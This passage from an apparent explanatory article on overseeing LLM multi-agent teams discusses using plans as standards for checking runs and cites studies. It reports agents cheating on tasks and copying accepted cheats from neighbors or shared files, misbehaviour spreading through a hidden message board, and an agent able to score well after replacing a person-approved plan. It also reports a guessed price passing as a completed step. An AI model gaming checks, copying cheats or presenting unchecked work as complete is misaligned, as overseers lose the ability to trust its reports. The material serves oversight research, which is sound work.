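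- **Who sees whose work.** In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbors, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Hiding teammates' work would prevent copying, but the agents could no longer build on it.
- **Who continues the work.** Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 percent.
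- **When agents can raise an alarm.** After an honest agent's warning, 20 percent cheated if the software hadn't marked the planted cheat as accepted, and 82 percent if it had.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests, based on only a few cases, that a team's likely failures can be predicted from its design. In one example, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. An experienced reader might anticipate such a failure from the plan.

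A plan may also omit ways that agents influence each other. A plan graph has arrows for named inputs and outputs but may have none for a folder that every agent can open, and people reviewing the plan can't approve or reject a channel it doesn't show. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which bad behavior seems to have spread through one such channel, a message board that agents were unlikely to find unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

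### Using the plan as a standard after the run

A plan is also useful after the run, because people can compare it with the trace. If the library team stopped before writing its recommendation, the comparison would show the missing step, and it would also show any step the agents repeated. Repeating steps and stopping early together make up 21.9 percent of MAST's labels, and people can't see either fault before the run.

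But a difference between the plan and the run isn't always a fault. Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in more than 90 percent of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An agent may need to query a service several times to see whether it is recovering.

Someone also has to decide which plan a run should be judged against. Oota and colleagues instructed a language model to score how well a run followed its plan, using the revised plan if the agent had changed it. That is reasonable for studying agents, but an agent could get a high score after replacing a plan that a person had approved. For oversight, the comparison should start from the approved plan.

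The most detailed evidence on such checks comes from Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*. They used several language models as judges. One judged whether the plan was good, another judged whether the agents followed it, and others checked things such as tool use and consistency. On 59 runs of a research team with a manager agent and a search agent, the judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had labeled, while a single general judge found at most 154.

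This supports asking separate questions about the plan and the run, but it doesn't show how much having a plan helped, because the specialized judges also had more detailed instructions and examples, and only some of them used the plan. Judging the plan itself was difficult. The judge for plan quality found 52.4 percent of the relevant errors with handwritten instructions, and 76.2 percent after software had improved them.

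A more direct use of the plan is to check whether each step achieved its intended result. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a language model made such checks, and the researchers agreed with it in 41 of 50 cases. Explicit plans probably make these checks easier. *VerifyMAS* (2026) found that models were generally better at detecting clear violations, such as an agent departing from its role, than at detecting missing coordination.

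The comparison can still miss an error when the agents follow every step. In Magentic-UI's aquarium task, an agent guessed a ticket price, but a summary would still show the step "find the prices" as completed. Wang and colleagues found that 72 percent of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that no agent acted on it in 88 percent of those runs. A checker would have to read that evidence as well as check that the steps were completed.

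Vaid's experiments show that an explicit rule can work well as a standard but may help little if the check comes late. An AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the file would stop cheating from spreading.
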